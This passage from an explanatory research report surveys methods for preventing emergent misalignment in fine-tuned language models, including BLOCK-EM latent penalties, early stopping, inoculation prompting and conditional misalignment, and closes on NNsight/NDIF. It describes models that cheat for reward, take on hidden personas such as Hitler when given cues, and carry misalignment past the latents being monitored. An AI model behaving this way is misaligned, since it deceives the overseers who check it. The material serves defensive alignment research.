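Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, judge that CAFT offers a better trade-off between alignment and task performance than early stopping, which ends training before misalignment appears. They object that CAFT takes a lot of work, because each model needs its own sparse autoencoder and people to interpret its features. The PCA version doesn't need an autoencoder, but people still have to do the interpretation. CAFT's developers tested it on only two models, with 24 and 32 billion weights. In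 Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments with insecure code, the only open models that became misaligned in both training runs had more than 200 billion weights.

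## Can sparse autoencoder features be held in place while a model trains?

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept from the activations, along with any legitimate use the original model made of it. A gentler option is to keep the concept and penalise the model only when training strengthens it. BLOCK-EM, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, does this with a penalty on selected sparse autoencoder latents.

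### Finding the latents that control misalignment

The search starts with two models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a copy that became misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu read both through a sparse autoencoder from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It covers the output of the 20th of the model's 32 layers and has about 131,000 latents. Three stages reduce these to 20:

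1. **Compare the models.** Both models process the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used in their work on persona latents. For each latent, the researchers subtract its average activation in the original model from its average in the misaligned copy. They keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. **Test each latent by steering.** They push the original model along the latent's direction, the way fine-tuning moved it, and measure how much misalignment this induces. Then they push the misaligned copy the opposite way and measure how much misalignment this repairs. The latent's score is the sum of the two effects, and up to 80 latents go through.
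3. **Rank the survivors under a quality limit.** Strong steering makes text incoherent, and some latents reach that point sooner than others. The researchers try a range of strengths for each latent, find the largest one at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and compare the latents at those strengths.

For example, if steering along a latent raised misalignment in the original model from 0% to 15% and lowered it in the copy from 40% to 25%, the latent would score 30 points. The 20 latents in the main experiments averaged 24 points. To choose that set, Ustaomeroglu and Qu discarded any finalists that could not induce misalignment and ranked the rest by repair alone, but they found little difference between the two rules.

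The steering tests are the most resource-intensive part of the search, but they were necessary. Misalignment did not fall when the researchers penalised 20 random latents, and it fell only partly when they skipped the steering tests and penalised the 20 latents that had changed most. Many latents presumably change because the misaligned model writes about different things, and holding those in place does little to reduce misalignment.

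No single latent was responsible for most of the effect. Misalignment fell as the researchers penalised more latents, with a sharp drop at about 13. They suspected that the three latents added between 10 and 13 caused this drop, but penalising only those three had a weak effect. Wang and colleagues found one especially strong "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o, but blocking only the strongest latent in this model would have left most of the misalignment in place.

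### A penalty that works in one direction

Let zₖ be the activation of latent k in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ its activation in the frozen original model on the same text. K⁺ is the set of latents that rise with misalignment and K⁻ the set that fall. At each token of the training answer, the penalty is

P = Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² over K⁺ + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² over K⁻

The training program averages P over the tokens and minimises

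L = L(ordinary) + λ · P(average)

where λ sets the strength. The table shows an invented example with three latents at one token.

| Latent | Original model | Model in training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with misalignment | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.0009 |
| Rises with misalignment | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Falls with misalignment | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.0004 |

The total is 0.0013, so with λ = 1,000 the penalty adds 1.3 to the loss at this token. The second latent moved much further than the others but adds nothing to the penalty, because it moved away from misalignment.

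The direction of movement matters. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu randomly swapped latents between K⁺ and K⁻, the method was much less effective. It was also less effective when they penalised only one of the two sets.

In the one-number example from preventative steering, the trait *a* starts at 1 and the data fit best at 5. With this penalty, the loss becomes

L = (a − 5)² + λ · max(0, a − 1)²

which is lowest at a = (5 + λ)/(1 + λ). Training therefore ends at 3 if λ is 1, at 1.4 if λ is 9 and at 1.04 if λ is 99. The penalty never quite stops the trait from growing, but it makes growth expensive. If *a* had been 5 in the original model, the reference value would also be 5 and the penalty would do nothing. Like ablation, and unlike steering, this method is therefore a way to prevent a trait and not to remove one.

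### Results in six domains

Each training run used LoRA and made one pass through 5,900 examples from a single domain, such as bad financial, medical or legal advice, or code with security flaws. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then tested the model on 29 general prompts that they had not used in the search. Two language models graded each answer for misalignment on a scale of 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

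After ordinary training on financial advice, 40% of answers were misaligned. A penalty with λ = 1,000 cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. Raising λ to 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent.

The researchers next used the same 20 latents, found with financial data, while training on six different domains. At λ = 13,000, misalignment was 93% lower on average than with ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The abstract's claim of no degradation is therefore slightly overstated, but both effects are small. Latents found with health advice also worked on financial advice. This transfer is useful because a developer wouldn't need a new search for every data set. The procedure gave similar results on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own autoencoder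 and search.

A larger set of 42 latents seemed to do better still, and also improved performance on the narrow task. The paper gives this improvement as 40% in the text but 25% beside the graph, and doesn't explain why blocking misalignment should make a model better at giving bad advice.

The test is stricter than most because the narrow task is harmful. The model has to keep giving bad financial advice when someone asks about money, and stay well behaved on everything else. A method that made the model more cautious or more helpful in general would reduce misalignment but fail on the narrow task. Nadaf's ablation experiment had this problem. A legitimate task would probably be easier to separate from misalignment, though these experiments did not include one.

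Much of the incoherence seems to come from the layers after the penalty. The penalty's gradient reaches only the weights up to layer 20, so layers 21 to 32 train on the ordinary loss alone and can adapt to the changes it makes to their input. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment on financial advice fell from 38% to 3%, incoherence stayed near its normal level even at λ = 50,000, and performance on the narrow task did not decline. A penalty at the last layer was much less effective, although the autoencoder there came from a slightly different version of the model.

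### Comparison with other methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested four other methods on the same six domains: preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering the finished model as it generates text, and KL regularisation. KL regularisation penalises any change from the original model's token probabilities, so it discourages useful as well as harmful learning. They varied the strength of the methods and plotted the reduction in misalignment against performance on the narrow task. BLOCK-EM had the best trade-off. For a similar reduction in misalignment, KL regularisation typically lowered performance on the narrow task more than BLOCK-EM did.

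BLOCK-EM's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the results of the other methods depend heavily on how they are set up, as Grant and colleagues found when they varied the strength of steering. Riché and colleagues also compared several methods, and their own method came first too. BLOCK-EM had the benefit of a long search that used a misaligned copy of the model, while inoculation prompting needs only a sentence or two of text. BLOCK-EM's comparison leaves out concept ablation fine-tuning, which is probably the method most similar to it.

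### Misalignment returns with longer training

All these results come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes.

The penalty stayed near zero for the whole run, which means the 20 latents remained in place while the behaviour they had controlled came back without them. A developer who monitored only those latents would have concluded that the method was still working.

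Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Feature drift.** The model's representations changed so much that the latents no longer stood for the same things.
- **Incomplete coverage.** Other directions at layer 20 can also produce misalignment, and the 20 latents didn't include them.
- **Bypass in later layers.** Layers 21 to 32 learned to produce misaligned answers from a layer-20 vector that looked harmless.

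A small change to the one-number example shows the effect of incomplete coverage. Suppose a second direction, *c*, has the same effect as *a*, so the ordinary loss is (a + c − 5)². The penalty applies only to *a*, and *c* starts at 0 and changes more slowly. In a short run with a strong penalty, *a* stays near 1 and *c* barely moves, so the method appears to work. In a longer run, *c* rises to 4, and the model fits the data perfectly and has the whole trait even though the penalty is zero.

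### Tracing the misalignment to layer 20

To test for a bypass in later layers, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long runs with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't depend on changes in those layers.

They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model's run into another's. In the model that had become misaligned again after two passes, they replaced the output of layer 20 at every generated token with the original model's output for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 still had their fine-tuned weights, so those weights could not produce misaligned answers alone. In a separate experiment, they patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the 20th reduced misalignment more than patching the 20th or any later one.

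Patching replaces the whole vector, so it shows that the misalignment passes through layer 20 but not which directions carry it. To find those directions, the researchers repeated their search on the model that had become misaligned again. They found 20 promising latents at the same layer, with an average score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. They then penalised 100 latents from both searches during another long run, and misalignment stayed lower throughout. This supports the explanation that coverage was incomplete, although a set five times as large would probably have suppressed more misalignment anyway. However, a strong penalty on many latents can destabilise training.

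### Do the latents keep their meaning?

The evidence against feature drift is weaker. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite earlier work in which autoencoder features stayed fairly stable between a base model and its chat version. They also checked that the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer-20 activations well during the long run.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents behave as before. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared the model before and after. On a logical reasoning task, the raw activations at layer 22 hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.960. Chopra then passed the same activations through an autoencoder trained on the original model, and the latents from before and after training had a similarity of only 0.557.

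*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the original autoencoder's reconstructions were worse than a vector of zeros, and only 19% of the original features were still in use. With a simple penalty on how far the activations moved, the autoencoder reconstructed them almost as well as before training (23% of the variance was unexplained, compared with 22%), but only 67% of the features stayed the same. A reconstruction check like the one for BLOCK-EM can therefore rule out a complete breakdown, but it could miss a substantial change in which features are active.

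Neither study shows that the latents changed their meaning. A latent switches on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the vector can turn some latents on and others off. A model that has learned a new task should also use different features anyway. LoRA may cause less drift than training all the weights, but in the BLOCK-EM experiments drift is hard to distinguish from incomplete coverage. If a shift in the model's representations had moved the misalignment from the original latents to others, patching layer 20 would still have removed it, and a second search would still have found new latents.

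### Closing other routes

In other models, the problem does move to later layers. For *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, but the share of harmful requests that the 3-billion-weight model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3%. Probes showed that the model still represented these requests as harmful.

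Zhu and colleagues do not use an autoencoder. They find one direction per layer that separates refusing from complying, and penalise any movement along it compared with the original model:

L = L(ordinary) + γ · average over layers of [(h − h⁰)·u]²

Here h and h⁰ are the activations of the model in training and of the original model, u is the refusal direction, and γ is the strength of the penalty. Unlike BLOCK-EM's penalty, this one applies to movement in either direction along u.

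They first applied the penalty to layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model, where training had most disturbed the response to harmful requests. Movement in those layers fell almost to zero, but the layers after them moved as much as before, and the model was still unsafe. When they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, the model again fulfilled only 10.0% of harmful requests. It scored 25.9% on a difficult science test, compared with 28.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-weight model, a penalty on five layers was enough, and extending it too far made safety worse. A larger Qwen model and models from two other families did not show the same pattern of worse safety with intact reasoning.

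A developer therefore can't know in advance where training will bypass a penalty. In Llama, misalignment could return through layer 20 itself, while in the small Qwen model the unwanted change persisted in later layers. In both cases, the penalised quantity looked fine, and only testing the model's behaviour revealed the failure.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraints on activations need a matching constraint on weights. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, a small change in its output is approximately

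Δy ≈ W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

where W₀ and h₀ are the original values. Keeping Δh near zero still leaves ΔW free to change the output. A penalty on activations also applies only to the text that the trainer runs, so the changed weights might behave differently on other prompts.

Their method keeps safety-related latents close to their original values on a set of harmful prompts. It also removes the part of each weight update that would change a layer's output on such prompts. Averaged over three ordinary tasks, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 66.0% of the time after normal fine-tuning and 9.8% of the time with both constraints, with about the same accuracy on the tasks. Each constraint helped alone, but the combination worked best on all four models tested. These tests measured whether models answered explicitly harmful requests, so they don't show that the combination would stop emergent misalignment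 from returning.

Another way to improve coverage is to constrain all the features instead of a chosen few. Morelli and colleagues penalise CLIP for using features that were inactive in the original model on the same image, and for any change that the autoencoder can't express. The second penalty would close a gap in BLOCK-EM, which constrains only its chosen latents. On image recognition, Morelli and colleagues' method matched or beat the best existing ones. But it lets the model strengthen features that were already active, which could include a persona that the original model represents. Against emergent misalignment, it would probably have to be used alongside a targeted penalty.

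### What a host has to provide

Anyone who runs the model for a researcher, whether a developer or an academic service, would need four things to offer BLOCK-EM:

- a sparse autoencoder trained on the right layer of that particular model;
- a misaligned copy of the model, for the search;
- a frozen reference model that processes the same text at every training step;
- gradients that pass from the penalty through the autoencoder and into the weights being trained.

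The autoencoder takes the most resources, though some developers already have one. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes autoencoders that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained and released for every layer of seven of its models, the largest with 35 billion weights. The team also uses them in training. Its models sometimes switch language unexpectedly, for example by putting Chinese into an English answer. In the five models the team examined, the latent for Chinese became gradually more active over the tokens before a switch. Subtracting that latent's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had little effect. The team therefore added a penalty on such language latents to the fine-tuning loss, which reduced unexpected switching.

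This is close to what BLOCK-EM requires, and it comes from a developer working on its own models. But it was an easier case, because the team could find the right latents by comparing texts in different languages, without first training a model to misbehave.

BLOCK-EM needs only one ordinary fine-tuning run to make the misaligned copy, but testing the latents takes much more work. The first round steers 500 latents in two models on 44 prompts, which produces at least 44,000 answers. Ranking 80 latents at 15 strengths each could require another 105,600, and another language model has to grade all the answers. The search also needs a host that allows steering, which a service that only offers fine-tuning would not.

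The frozen reference takes less compute. It adds one forward pass per training step and no backward pass. With LoRA, the host wouldn't have to store a second model, because it could calculate the reference values from the original weights by switching the adapter off.

Peng and colleagues say their method, which also penalises changes in latents during training, can't be used on proprietary models without internal access.

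Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their sets of latents, so a researcher using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same autoencoder can skip the search and doesn't need a misaligned copy. For any other model, researchers would have to repeat the search, because one autoencoder's latents don't correspond to another's.

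## Can the same results be had without access to activations?

Activation methods take a lot of work, and access to the activations of closed models may be unnecessary for two reasons. A developer might prevent the same misalignment by changing only the data, the prompts or the length of training. Researchers who need activations can get them from open-weight models.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

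The simplest alternative is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and saved about eight checkpoints per run. They also trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 open-ended sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a language model scored the completions for alignment. They counted a checkpoint as safe if the two copies' scores did not differ significantly.

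In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last safe checkpoint had, on average, 93% of the final model's skill at writing insecure code. The figure was above 90% in five of these runs and 75% in the lowest. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only later.

A developer would find this harder to use than it looks from the numbers. Schreiber and Goldstein could recognise a safe checkpoint because they had a twin model trained on harmless data, and they had to test both models at every checkpoint. They would also have counted a checkpoint as safe if the difference between the two models was too small to reach statistical significance.

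The method did much worse on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the eventual fall in training loss, and none reached 90% before becoming misaligned. Some of this is due to the test, which includes questions about human safety that overlap with the training task. But it also shows a limit of early stopping, which can separate the narrow skill from misalignment only if the model learns them at different times. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last safe checkpoint came after about a fifth of the fall in loss. BLOCK-EM, the penalty on selected latents, worked on the same model with similar kinds of bad advice and kept nearly all of the narrow skill, though its developers used a different test of misalignment.

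Early stopping also requires checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein list it as a method that works on closed models, but they could not get intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o from OpenAI. They instead cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so another might work better. They recommend that companies give fine-tuning customers checkpoints and warn them automatically when a model's alignment changes. Both would be much easier to provide than activation access.

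### Training a model to recognise its own writing

Another approach is to add a second round of training on harmless data. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tagade, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and two open models to recognise their own writing. Each of the 2,000 examples contained a news article and two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, and the model had to pick its own.

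The idea came from a side effect of emergent misalignment. When Tagade and colleagues asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave inconsistent and often false answers. In nearly every case, the models also became no better than about chance at picking out their own summaries. If misalignment involves losing a stable identity, strengthening that identity might protect a model against it.

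Self-recognition training reversed most of the misalignment in GPT-4.1, but so did other kinds of training. The model had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and its average score across four measures of misalignment was 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Self-recognition training lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08, as did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions.

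The choice of data mattered more when the harmless training came first. All four data sets lowered GPT-4.1's average misalignment, but only self-recognition lowered every measure of it. Training on correct financial or medical advice made the model less truthful. On Qwen2.5-32B, the same two data sets increased the misalignment produced by later training on risky financial advice. Self-recognition never made results substantially worse, but it was not always the best option, and it helped GPT-4.1 less against later training on insecure code.

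Tagade and colleagues also trained models on the same summaries with random labels, which made misalignment worse in both open models. They take this as evidence that a disrupted identity contributes to misalignment, although random labels could do harm in other ways. They couldn't measure the effect on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected all the resulting models, so even a method that needs only data depends on what the company allows customers to train.

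### Inoculation prompting in commercial training

Inoculation prompting is the closest substitute for preventative steering, since it supplies the unwanted trait through text instead of a vector. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes steering as a variant of inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting also prevented far more of the trait than steering did on two of the four models that Grant and colleagues tested.

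Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting to train Claude. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In reinforcement learning like that used for the company's commercial models, a model that learned to cheat for reward also became misaligned in other ways. A prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. This is stronger evidence of practical value than there is for preventative steering or concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which researchers have tested only in experiments.

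Anthropic's post says that an effective prompt for this method can be hard to choose in advance, and that more passes through the training data sometimes weaken the effect. Riché and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning the prompt can encourage a model to try the unwanted strategy more often.

Adding ordinary data also competes well with methods that use activations. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Kaczér and colleagues of defences including preventative steering and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The most effective was mixing in general instruction-following examples, chosen because an aligned model was likely to produce them and a misaligned one was not.

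### Misalignment that needs a cue

These results would make a good case against activation access if the misalignment were really gone. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They first confirmed that the models looked aligned on the usual questions, then added cues that resembled the training data. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only with such cues.

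One of their data sets contained recipes, and only the recipes with fish or seafood had a poisonous ingredient. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The table shows this and three other results.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
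|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Similar teaching request | Near 0% | 7.1% |

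Although the cue was narrow, models gave harmful or extreme answers when it was present, even on subjects unrelated to the training data. Some remedies were weaker than others, but later training on 10,000 harmless examples left very little misalignment. A developer might reasonably accept that result for many uses.

The teaching example changes how we should interpret Betley and colleagues' result with educational requests. An innocent reason for the insecure code had seemed to prevent broad misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 that reason had become a cue for such misalignment.

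Inoculation prompting produced the strangest cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a data set that gives it a hidden Hitler persona, which appears when a question asks for answers in a particular format. They trained it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the training prompt was restored, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower set of cues.

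*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a related method that puts an invented token in the training prompts. On one set of tests, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and to 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. Negating the training prompt often did not prevent the effect.

Early stopping can have the same problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to bring out misalignment, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time under several of them, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53% and well above the 21 to 27% of the twin trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure twin and 74% for the fully trained model.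 Early stopping may therefore have prevented misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

### Can better data remove the cues?

Better prompts and data also reduce conditional misalignment, so the problem doesn't by itself favour activation methods. Dubiński and colleagues tested two features that their main experiments lacked but that Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has. In the first test, GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers to trivia questions instead of another model's. Misalignment under the original inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and prompts with similar wording no longer triggered any. In the second, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from written reasoning as well as final answers. Misalignment under the training prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

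Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, changed how the prompts are assigned. Ordinary inoculation adds the same prompt to every example, so the model never sees the wanted behaviour alone under a normal prompt. Their method works in three steps:

1. Find a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main experiments, these made up 5% of the data.
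2. Give the clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeat them until they fill 25% of the training run.
3. Give every other example the inoculation prompt.

The tests covered six pairs of traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In every case, models trained with this method showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Everything the method needs fits in a normal file of training examples, so a customer could use it without access to the model's internals.

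The result was not as good as training on entirely clean data, and a direct request could still bring out the unwanted trait. The developer also has to choose the clean examples carefully. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues let some bad examples into the clean set, the trait appeared much more often under unrelated prompts. Leaving clean examples out did little harm, so it is best to exclude doubtful ones. The need for careful selection makes the method less useful when nobody knows what is wrong with the data.

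### Do activation methods leave cues too?

Dubiński and colleagues left preventative steering out of their study because developers do not commonly use it in production. Riché and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison. They looked for "surprising backdoors", prompts that bring out an unwanted trait without asking for it. Some prompts negated the inoculation prompt, some copied its structure, and others shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data.

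In their main comparison, Riché and colleagues found many such backdoors after inoculation prompting and none after training with their basic inoculation adapter. An extended version also included preventative steering and CAFT. They describe its conclusions as similar but do not discuss how either method did. Samyani also compared steering with inoculation prompting in four settings and measured whether the trait became conditional. A reader asked whether those tests covered surprising cues, which are the concern here, or only direct requests for the trait. It is therefore still unclear whether activation methods leave fewer hidden cues.

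It is plausible that they would, because a user can repeat an inoculation prompt, or something like it, but can't type a steering vector. Riché and colleagues make the same argument for their adapters, which the developer also discards after training. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random vectors failed to protect a model, which also fits this view.

But an ordinary prompt might move the activations in the same direction as the vector and have a similar effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were best at bringing back a suppressed behaviour when their activations were closest to those under the inoculation prompt. Steering also doesn't make a model's behaviour independent of context, as Grant and colleagues' test with a different system prompt showed.

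Even if prompts and data turn out to be enough for training, developers would still have a reason to want access to activations for testing. The study of hidden-state similarity found that comparing activations predicted more accurately than comparing text which prompts would bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess the cue. A developer who relies on inoculation prompting could use activations to choose which prompts to test. This requires only read access to a finished model's activations, which is less access than preventative steering requires.

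### What would a closed model add to open-weight research?

Researchers who do need to intervene on activations during training can already do so with open-weight models. Most of the main experiments used models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, but much larger open models exist. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, using Thinking Machines' training service, Tinker. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. If researchers have tested an idea only on an 8-billion-weight model, lack of access to closed models doesn't yet explain why there is no evidence at larger scales.

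Studying a closed model could still add to work on open models. The closed model may be more capable than any open one, so it may show behaviour that open models don't. It has also been through the company's own post-training, which outsiders can only imitate. And people use it, so a problem in it matters more than the same problem in a research model.

Post-training is probably the strongest of these reasons. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. An outsider could build a similar training process around an open model but could not know how closely it matched the real one. Dubiński and colleagues had this problem when trying to explain why inoculation prompting worked so well at Anthropic. They suggested that training on the model's own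 answers, including its reasoning, and using a less harmful target behaviour could all have helped. They could test some of these features separately in ordinary fine-tuning, but not in Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

However, findings from open models may carry over to closed ones. A developer has full access to its own model, so it can test methods that outsiders developed on open ones. Some findings do seem general. For example, mixing harmless data with insecure code produced conditional misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1.

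The size of an effect carries over between models much less reliably. The teaching request that made 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned did so for only 0.3% of GPT-4o's, though OpenAI made both models. Training on a model's own answers greatly reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Researchers can use open models to discover a problem or invent a remedy, but someone still has to test the remedy on the model that people will use. If the developer does this, the argument for outside access depends on whether outsiders should be able to check the result.

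Outsiders are also losing the access to closed models that made many of these comparisons possible. Tagade and colleagues relied on the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is closing. So did Dubiński and colleagues, who also needed special permission from OpenAI to fine-tune without its safety filters. Without such a service, outsiders can't test even data-only remedies on closed models.

### Evidence from larger models

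Emergent misalignment seems to be worse in larger models, so a method that works on an 8-billion-weight model may have been tested on an easier version of the problem. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the misalignment that insecure code caused. The correlation was 0.90 for medical advice, which they tested only on the open models. A few very large models strongly influence the result for code, and size is hard to separate from differences between model families.

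There is little evidence on how activation methods scale. Riché and colleagues ran experiments on models with up to 70 billion weights, but no two experiments differed only in model size. The traits, data or model family also changed, so we can't tell from the results whether the methods get better or worse with scale. Schreiber and Goldstein note that nobody has tested CAFT across the range of model sizes and families in their study.

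No good test of this kind exists even for steering a finished model. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a direction that reduced the effects of insecure-code training in four model families, but only in models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The paper warns that representations in larger models may be more entangled. Thinking Machines also considers it an open question which safety trends researchers can predict from smaller training runs.

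The most useful next experiment would probably apply preventative steering or CAFT to an open model with more than 200 billion weights, the range where insecure code most reliably causes misalignment. It should include the cues that Dubiński and colleagues used, and compare the results with those of early stopping and the improved form of inoculation prompting. Researchers could do this without a closed model, but they would need either enough hardware to train a very large model directly or a host that lets them change activations during training.

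## How do NNsight and NDIF let researchers work inside a model they do not hold?

Researchers who lack the hardware for a very large model need someone else to run it and a way to run their own code inside it. NNsight is a free software library for writing the experiment. Researchers use it on their own computers, in the style of PyTorch, a widely used Python toolkit for neural networks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that holds the model's weights, runs the experiment inside the model and returns the results the researcher asked for. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops NDIF with a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

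### Why interpretability research stayed on small models

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) described the design of both systems in *NNsight and NDIF*. To show the need for these systems, they surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models, drawn from the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' primer. They looked up the score of the largest model in each paper on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although much stronger open models were available by then.

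The gap in size between the open models that developers release and the models that researchers study had also grown. In 2019 and 2020, the median model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this partly to hardware and engineering. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run, spread over several machines, and the researcher then has to fit their experiment into the code that splits the model across those machines.

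These figures stop in 2024, and some of the MMLU scores are estimates based on models of similar size. But work on training-time interventions fits the same pattern, since most of it used small models.

### Making a model finish a sentence with "lie"

The first example that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give is a small change to Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the experiment switches on three neurons in a layer about halfway through the model. A neuron here is one entry in the wide vector that a layer's feed-forward part computes before it writes to the residual stream. The experiment runs like this:

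1. The researcher names the model. NNsight builds a skeleton of it on their computer, with the name and shape of every part but no weights.
2. The researcher opens a block of code, gives it the prompt and adds the setting `remote=True`.
3. One line in the block sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt. Another asks NNsight to save the model's final output.
4. When the block ends, NNsight sends the experiment to NDIF. Nothing has run until this point.
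5. NDIF runs the model on the prompt and overwrites the three neurons when it reaches that layer. The later layers compute from the changed values.
6. NDIF sends back the scores for the next token, and the researcher's computer picks the highest.

The model answers "lie" instead of "truth". The example demonstrates the software, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues do not test whether the same neurons reverse the meaning of other sentences. The intervention takes three lines in NNsight and six in ordinary PyTorch, where the researcher also has to load the whole model first.

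### Getters, setters and saved values

NNsight turns the lines in the block into an intervention graph, a description of the experiment that a server can read and run. PyTorch and similar toolkits already treat a neural network as a graph. It contains values, such as the residual stream after layer 20, and operations, such as layer 21, which take values in and produce a new one. The experiment is a second, smaller graph of the same kind, and two sorts of link join it to the model's graph:

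- A **getter** takes a value from the model and passes it to an operation in the experiment.
- A **setter** takes a value from the experiment and passes it to an operation in the model, in place of the value the model computed.

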